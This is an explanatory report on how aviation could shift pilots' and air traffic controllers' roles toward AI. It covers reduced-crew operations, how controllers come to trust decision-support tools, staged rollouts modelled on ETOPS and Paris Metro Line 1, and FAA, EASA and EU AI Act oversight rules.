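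Supporters also argue that eMCO would reduce fatigue, as ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) acknowledges. Fatigue is common among pilots. In an October 2026 European Cockpit Association survey of about 7,200 pilots (Daleo, *Survey*, 2026), nearly 77% reported at least one "microsleep", a brief, involuntary lapse into sleep, in the cockpit during the previous four weeks (Walsh, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, 2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

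Both sides can cite this result. Two hours of planned sleep should make a pilot more alert for landing, but nobody would notice if a pilot alone at the controls nodded off. The survey can't show which effect would be larger.

Automation might also prevent some accidents that two pilots can't. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. People in all of Stewart and Harris's focus groups brought up this crash. Some saw it as proof that one pilot isn't enough, although the aircraft had two. Stewart and Harris suggest that the technology needed for single-pilot flight could take control in such a case. eMCO without that technology might increase the danger, because it would regularly leave one pilot alone at the controls for hours.

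Whitley also reports that Boeing has described some of the resistance as "psychological barriers". For now, refusing is reasonable, because the companies haven't shown that smaller crews are equally safe and gave EASA's researchers few details of the equipment they were relying on. Boeing's description would be fair if people still refused after the companies had shown equal safety. But the campaign's demand for two pilots on every flight is also hard to justify as a permanent rule, because the campaign doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to change it.

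### Who took part in EASA's study?

EASA's eMCO study consulted both sides but kept most of the discussion private. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists among the key participants regulators, pilots' associations, the airline association IATA, organisations for controllers and air traffic services, and the manufacturers Airbus, Embraer and Dassault. The list includes no passenger group, which supports the ITF's complaint that nobody asked travellers.

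The subject proved "very sensitive", and professional associations and unions paid increasing attention to it. In September 2023 EASA asked the researchers to stop updating and promoting their own website, so that the agency's page would be the only official source. The researchers also decided not to open a LinkedIn account, and EASA chose to keep the project out of public conferences. The final event, planned as a public one for at least 50 outside participants, became a restricted online meeting with 28 people.

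EASA did publish the project's reports, including minutes of the workshops, and the restrictions may also have let companies and unions speak more freely. But they made it harder for EASA to answer the project's critics. The researchers drafted nine questions and answers in response to growing criticism, and the text was still waiting for EASA's approval when the study ended in June 2025.

### How controllers come to trust colleagues and tools

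Passengers and pilots in these surveys mostly judge systems they have never used. Air traffic controllers work with decision-support software every day, so their trust is based on experience. Procter and Rouncefield studied this trust by observing two British control rooms, watching trainees in simulators, and talking to controllers and instructors.

Air traffic controllers work in "watches", groups that share the same shifts. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how a controller working with a familiar, experienced colleague uses unspoken agreements and shortcuts, which can get aircraft through faster and save fuel. With a newly qualified colleague, the same controller makes intentions explicit and works more formally. The controller still trusts the newcomer to do the job, because both have passed the same training and assessment. Controllers therefore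 start with trust based on the institution, then adjust it as they gain experience of working with the person.

Controllers judge software in a similar way. They learn where a tool tends to be wrong, check it against other tools, and share what they find with the rest of the watch. One of the 12 controllers interviewed for the earlier study said a tool was right about 90% of the time, but said of some situations, "I've been caught out here before" (Procter and Rouncefield). The researchers call the boundaries between a tool's reliable and unreliable behaviour "trust contours".

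Controllers might reasonably prefer a less accurate tool if they can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an old tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 predictions, but 90 of them occur in situations that controllers recognise and check. That leaves 10 unexpected mistakes. A new tool makes only 30 mistakes, but nobody can tell when they are likely, so controllers face three times as many unexpected mistakes.

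With experience, controllers could learn the new tool's weaknesses too. But if developers updated it every few months, some of that knowledge would go out of date each time. Developers could help by testing each version on the same difficult situations and telling controllers which results had changed. Procter and Rouncefield argue that controllers need to see enough of an AI agent's reasoning to judge when its actions are appropriate.

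These studies are good evidence of how controllers form trust, but not of whether that trust is justified, because none of them compared controllers' opinions of a tool with its actual errors. A controller who has never experienced a problem with a particular weakness in a tool may trust it too much in situations where that weakness matters.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A series of experiments tested whether air traffic controllers judge advice only by its quality. The researchers recorded how each controller resolved a conflict between aircraft in a simulator. Later they showed the controller a disguised version of the same conflict and presented the controller's own earlier solution as advice from software.

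*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports simulations with 16 professional air traffic controllers. The controllers accepted advice more often, and responded to it faster, when it matched their own way of solving conflicts. But they sometimes rejected solutions they had chosen themselves.

Controllers may have rejected the advice because they don't solve the same problem the same way every time, which is a simpler explanation than prejudice against machines. If a controller turns the northern aircraft in eight out of ten identical conflicts and the southern one in the other two, that controller might reject advice to turn the northern aircraft 20% of the time without any prejudice.

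*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, used simulations with 14 controllers designed to separate three explanations for rejecting advice: inconsistency, bias against the source of the advice, and the way the display presented it. Telling controllers that the same advice came from a colleague tests directly for bias. If they accept it more often, the label is affecting their judgement, but if they reject it just as often, inconsistency or the display is a better explanation.

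The benefit of matching a controller's own methods is also less certain than the 2013 result suggests. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainees accepted advice more often when it matched their own methods. The difference was about as large as in earlier studies but wasn't statistically significant. With only nine people, the result doesn't confirm the effect or count much against it.

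If the effect is real, developers could make AI more acceptable by training it to imitate each controller. But that could make it less useful as a safety check. A controller who tends to underestimate how fast aircraft descend would get advice based on the same mistake, and would probably accept it. Developers could instead have the AI imitate the controller's habits only when several solutions are equally safe, such as turning an aircraft left or right. When the AI recommends something different for safety, it could explain why.

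## How can operators' roles be changed without losing safety on the way?

Employers can introduce an AI system in stages, giving it more authority only after it has done well with less. This protects people only if somebody decides beforehand what evidence will justify the next stage, and if the employer can still return to an earlier stage when the results are bad.

### Five ways to introduce a system

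| Strategy | Evidence needed | What should trigger the next step | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, in which nobody sees the software's decisions | Comparison with operators' decisions and with what happened | Missed dangers and false alarms stay below limits set in advance | There is nothing to undo |
| Advice only | Tests of operators with and without the advice, some of it deliberately wrong | Operators do better with it and reject most bad advice | Switch it off |
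| Action with approval | The share of planted mistakes that operators catch | Operators catch enough of them in time | Return to advice |
| Action under supervision | Surprise takeovers after months of routine work | Supervisors still take over safely | Return control to operators, if enough of them are still in practice |
| Limits on route, weather or cargo | Separate results for each condition | A good record within the limits, and tests outside them | Restore the limit |

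Silent running is the safest way to start, but it measures common errors better than rare ones. Suppose a control centre deals with 200 potential conflicts between aircraft a day. If the software misses none in 15 days, or 3,000 conflicts, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a million would take 41 years. Silent running also can't show how controllers would react to the software, or what would have happened if an aircraft had followed its instructions instead of theirs.

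Approval rates are poor evidence that controllers can safely move from approving proposals to supervising the software. If controllers approve 99% of the software's proposals, the software may be excellent or the controllers may have stopped checking. Planting mistakes in a simulator helps show which is true.

At any stage, a change in operators' roles can be limited to certain places or types of operation. Such limits make it easier to scale back, as when Waymo stopped using freeways but kept its taxis running on city streets. Trying reduced crews on cargo flights first would put fewer people on board at risk, though just as many on the ground. But many cargo flights operate at night, so the trial might make fatigue look worse than it would be on daytime passenger flights.

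The FAA's rapid expansion of its planning software, SMART, shows what can go wrong when the trigger is unclear. In October, Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO, Congress's audit office, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Two weeks after the expansion, House Democrats were still asking for details of safety testing, training and oversight, according to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). The expansion may have been safe, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped it.

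### Twin-engine flights over oceans

The best-known example of staged permission in aviation is ETOPS, the rules for flying twin-engine airliners far from an airport. From 1953, US regulators generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at single-engine speed. The FAA began approving flights up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2014, EASA approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes.

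The main evidence was how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's 1988 guidance set a target of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit. An airline normally also needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before it could apply for 180.

A longer limit could be safer than a shorter one if the engines were reliable enough. Consider a ten-hour flight, on which the two engines run for 20 engine hours in total:

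- At the 120-minute standard, the chance that one engine shuts down is about 1 in 1,000. The chance that the other then fails during a two-hour diversion is 1 in 10,000, so both fail on about one flight in 10 million.
- At the 180-minute standard, the corresponding chances are 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 17,000, so both fail on about one flight in 42 million.

This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. In April 2018 the FAA found a case where they might not be. Compressor blades had cracked in one type of Rolls-Royce engine on the Boeing 787. If one engine shut down, the other would have to work harder, which made it more likely to fail. The FAA cut the limit for those aircraft from 330 minutes to 140. Airlines had to change some routes but could keep flying the aircraft.

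Regulators didn't always wait for airline experience. In 1995 the FAA relied on extensive testing to approve the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes as it entered service. European regulators initially approved it for 120 minutes.

ETOPS worked because engine shutdowns are easy to count, common enough to measure and rarely fatal. The closest equivalent for AI is how often an operator corrects it, but that count leaves out mistakes the operator doesn't notice. An engine type also stays in service for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. If a trial takes six months and a new version comes out every three, the evidence will always be about an old version unless the developer agrees to freeze the software.

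ETOPS let airlines cross oceans with two engines instead of three or four, but it didn't lead to single-engine airliners. That makes it a better precedent for eMCO, in which the second pilot stays on board, than for single-pilot operations.

### Paris Metro Line 1

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, converted Line 1 (opened in 1900) to driverless trains without a long closure. Workers installed doors along the platform edges, mostly at night. The first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011 and shared the line with conventional trains until December 2012.

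RATP had been running a driverless line, Line 14, since 1998. It also negotiated a staff agreement that let Line 1's drivers move to other lines or train for new supervisory jobs. The driving positions on Line 1 disappeared, but the drivers stayed employed.

The agreement was affordable partly because RATP converted one line at a time. Suppose a metro has 14 lines of equal size and its drivers have 40-year careers, so 2.5% of them retire each year. Converting one line would remove about 7% of the driving jobs, which retirements would absorb in about three years. If the company converted every line at once, drivers would have no other lines to move to.

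For more than a year, RATP could have relied on its conventional trains if the new ones had failed. It then moved the conventional trains to Line 4, after which going back would have been much harder.

The technical side of the conversion is a weak precedent for AI in aircraft or on roads, because a metro has its own track and its trains can usually stop safely. Line 1's computers also follow rules that engineers wrote, and the platform doors removed one of the main hazards drivers used to watch for. The agreement on jobs is more widely useful, because it didn't depend on how the trains worked. But it required an employer large enough to have other work for its drivers, and a small airline might not have other work for its pilots.

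### EASA's plan to start with two pilots

EASA wants to try new cockpit technology on two-pilot aircraft before it considers smaller crews. It describes a "smart cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload, monitor their performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and guard against security threats.

Introducing the equipment first in cockpits with two pilots makes sense. Passengers would benefit from it even if crews never shrank, and if it failed to detect that one pilot had collapsed, the other could take over.

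The trial could also be slow. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than one collapse in ten, testers would need to see it detect 29 in a row. The highest estimate for pilots under 65 is about one sudden collapse per million pilot-hours. At that rate, a thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year with two pilots would have only six cases a year, so the trial would take almost five years. Milder impairment is more common, but it is harder to tell whether the monitor was right.

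EASA would also need a stage to test how pilots cope with hours alone, perhaps with the second pilot awake nearby, stepping in only when necessary.

EASA's priorities could soon change. The agency extended its current safety strategy to the end of 2026 and expected a full revision around then, to apply from 2027, according to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025).

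EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI deal with the software itself. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says the evidence required should be proportionate to the risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. If somebody fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may need no separate approval. The evidence required should therefore increase as operators check less. EASA also wants authorities to ask how a company will notice if a system's performance declines once it is in service, which matters because a system that passed its tests can get worse when traffic or weather patterns change.

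### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, also recommends that companies start small, using AI first in experimental aircraft, in small drones and for functions whose failure would have minor effects. The FAA would then use that experience to write guidance for more critical systems.

The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can test a learned system before it flies, and must repeat the safety work for each new version. A learning system could become less safe between inspections, so the FAA treats it as a research subject and gives it lower priority.

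The FAA insists that AI is a tool and "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions, while EASA uses a virtual co-pilot as an example of human-AI collaboration. The FAA worries that describing AI in human terms blurs who is responsible and might lead pilots to expect a system to fail the way a person does. Modern AI models can discuss a problem with a pilot, which makes the comparison with a colleague less far-fetched than it was, but the FAA's point about responsibility still holds because the designer is accountable for the design.

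Experience with drones will help the FAA learn how to assess AI, but it won't prove that a more critical system is safe. A million safe drone flights are little evidence that a cockpit system meets a requirement to fail less than once in a billion hours.

In 2024 the FAA thought that regulators and industry might agree on how to assess the most critical learned systems within three to five years (2027 to 2029). It planned draft policies for late 2024 and papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but gave no date for its general guidance. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, though the agency could have issued some earlier.

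The industry groups SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) are also writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which in August 2025 they were aiming to publish in June 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

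The roadmap wouldn't have settled the dispute over SMART. It covers aircraft and related systems, and excludes AI that makes airspace use more efficient, which is SMART's main purpose.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

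This duty applies to aviation only indirectly. The Act exempts aviation products from most of its requirements, but instructs the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, extended this instruction to seven more articles of aviation law. EASA's proposed rules are meant to turn the general requirements into detailed ones.

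The same regulation delayed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated), standards bodies had published only one standard by October 2026, on quality management.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's plan for cockpit technology | Part of its current safety plan | A revised plan, to apply from 2027 |
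| EASA's rules on trustworthy AI | Proposed, not binding | A second proposal for particular parts of aviation, originally due in 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | A strategy, not a set of binding rules | General guidance, with no date |
| EU oversight duty | In law, but not yet in application | 2 December 2027 for listed uses of AI; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products it covers directly |

The oversight duty is useful because it concerns what people can actually do. A supervisor who has only two seconds to understand and stop a dangerous manoeuvre isn't overseeing it effectively. But the Act doesn't require the supervisor to be on board or limit how many machines one person supervises, so it could make relocating operators safer without preventing job losses. Its effect on pilots and controllers will depend on the rules EASA writes and how strictly authorities test oversight.

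### NASA's findings on new roles

New kinds of aircraft raise these problems sooner than airliners do. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues presented in May 2025, examines electric air taxis and delivery drones. In some designs one pilot works with advanced automation, and in others a few people look after many aircraft.

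Neogi and colleagues point out that regulators wrote today's certification rules for aircraft that pilots use as tools. Engineers who analyse a possible failure have to describe how the crew would respond. They can draw on decades of experience with conventional cockpits, but a new division of work between crew and machine requires new experiments, and the industry has no well-established method for checking assumptions about crew responses. Aviation authorities asked standards committees to work on this problem after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

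Unplanned responses are even harder to replace. Neogi and colleagues cite an earlier study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents, the crew had no checklist for the problem. Engineers who built a new role from written procedures alone would leave out these unplanned responses.

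NASA also funded simulations to study who should check whom. In one, a team of people and machines ran a delivery service with five electric vehicles, one of which had a failing battery, making 60 flights in a day. None of the monitoring methods detected the problem perfectly. Checking took time and information, and busy team members put it off until it was too late to help. In real work, a skipped check usually has no immediate consequence, so nobody notices. Airlines counter this by making cross-checks a formal part of the crew's job, and new operations may need something similar.

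Another NASA-funded team, at MIT, examined 101 interactions between controllers, human or automated, in existing and proposed aerospace systems. The proposed systems tended to have more complicated arrangements, such as authority that passes back and forth between controllers during a flight. The sample wasn't representative, but it suggests that designers are adding the features that are hardest to analyse.

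Gradual change can still be unsafe, according to Neogi and colleagues, because even a small change to a familiar role can create hazards that may stay hidden until the system has been in service for a long time. They recommend starting with work such as fighting wildfires and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk also stand to gain a lot. That is a better ethical basis than convenience, but emergencies are difficult conditions in which to test a new aircraft, so a company could first practise the same tasks away from a real fire.

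### Keeping enough skilled people

If an employer cuts operator positions as soon as a software trial begins, the trial becomes hard to reverse, because experienced operators take years to replace. It is safer to keep the old staffing until the results are in, though the employer then has to pay for both the software and the operators.

Manual practice and regular tests without the AI have to continue for the same reason. If operators' scores fall below what the safety case assumes, the employer should pause the transition or give them more practice.

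Retraining works best when people have time and another job to move into. Line 1's drivers had both, but many of the flight engineers who had never been pilots did not. A company could offer operators jobs in remote centres, training departments or safety monitoring, but there will often be fewer of these jobs than the company removes.

Cutting jobs through retirement avoids layoffs but is slow. With 40-year careers and level traffic, reducing a workforce by a third would take about 13 years even with no hiring. By then every operator would have at least 13 years' experience, and the employer would later have too few people to replace its senior operators. Hiring at half the normal rate would avoid that shortage but take about 27 years.

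Recruitment may fail before the automation is ready. Forecasts that pilots' jobs will disappear will deter people from spending years and a lot of money on training. If hospitals had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would now be short of them. EASA has already made the shortage of competent personnel one of its strategic concerns. Employers could reduce the risk to recruits by paying for their training, guaranteeing a minimum period of work, or teaching skills also useful in a supervisory job.

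Operators should help to design the new role because they know about work that no procedure mentions, such as noticing that a colleague is unwell. But a pilot who expects to lose a job may judge the machine harshly, and its manufacturer may judge it generously. Agreeing on the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results limits both biases. The tests should also include ordinary operators, since volunteers for a trial may be unusually skilled or enthusiastic.

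### Do gradual steps disguise replacement?

Critics of staged automation argue that each step looks harmless but leads towards removing the operator. Unions make this argument about eMCO, and regulators' plans partly support it. According to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024), EASA's AI roadmap begins with assistance for pilots, and EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA's roadmap makes no such forecast. Neogi and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the aim is the best division of work between people and machines, or whether everyone presumes that the goal is full autonomy.

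EASA's forecast is public, so "disguise" is too strong a word. But a company would be misleading its pilots if it told them a system was only there to help them while planning to use the data to remove them. Pilots might then reasonably refuse to take part. Companies should state their long-term aim before the first trial, even if they aren't sure they will reach it.

Regulators can still refuse any step if the evidence is poor, and they sometimes do. EASA declined to move ahead with eMCO in 2025, and the FAA shortened the permitted distance for some 787s long after approving it.

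Small losses of safety can build up when operators' roles change in stages. Suppose regulators compare each new arrangement with the one before it, and their tests can't detect a 5% increase in risk. After five such increases, the risk could be about 28% higher, even though every stage passed its test. Comparing each stage with the original arrangement would make the total increase easier to detect.

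Skill loss can also distort comparisons between AI and human operators, because an AI that hasn't improved can outperform an operator who has lost practice. Regulators should therefore keep the operators' original scores as the benchmark.

Refusing a change is only a real option while the previous arrangement still exists. An airline can go back to two pilots if its aircraft have two seats and it employs enough pilots, but this becomes hard once manufacturers have built cockpits for one person and flying schools have closed. Regulators should demand the strongest evidence before allowing changes that are this hard to reverse, even when the software has hardly changed.
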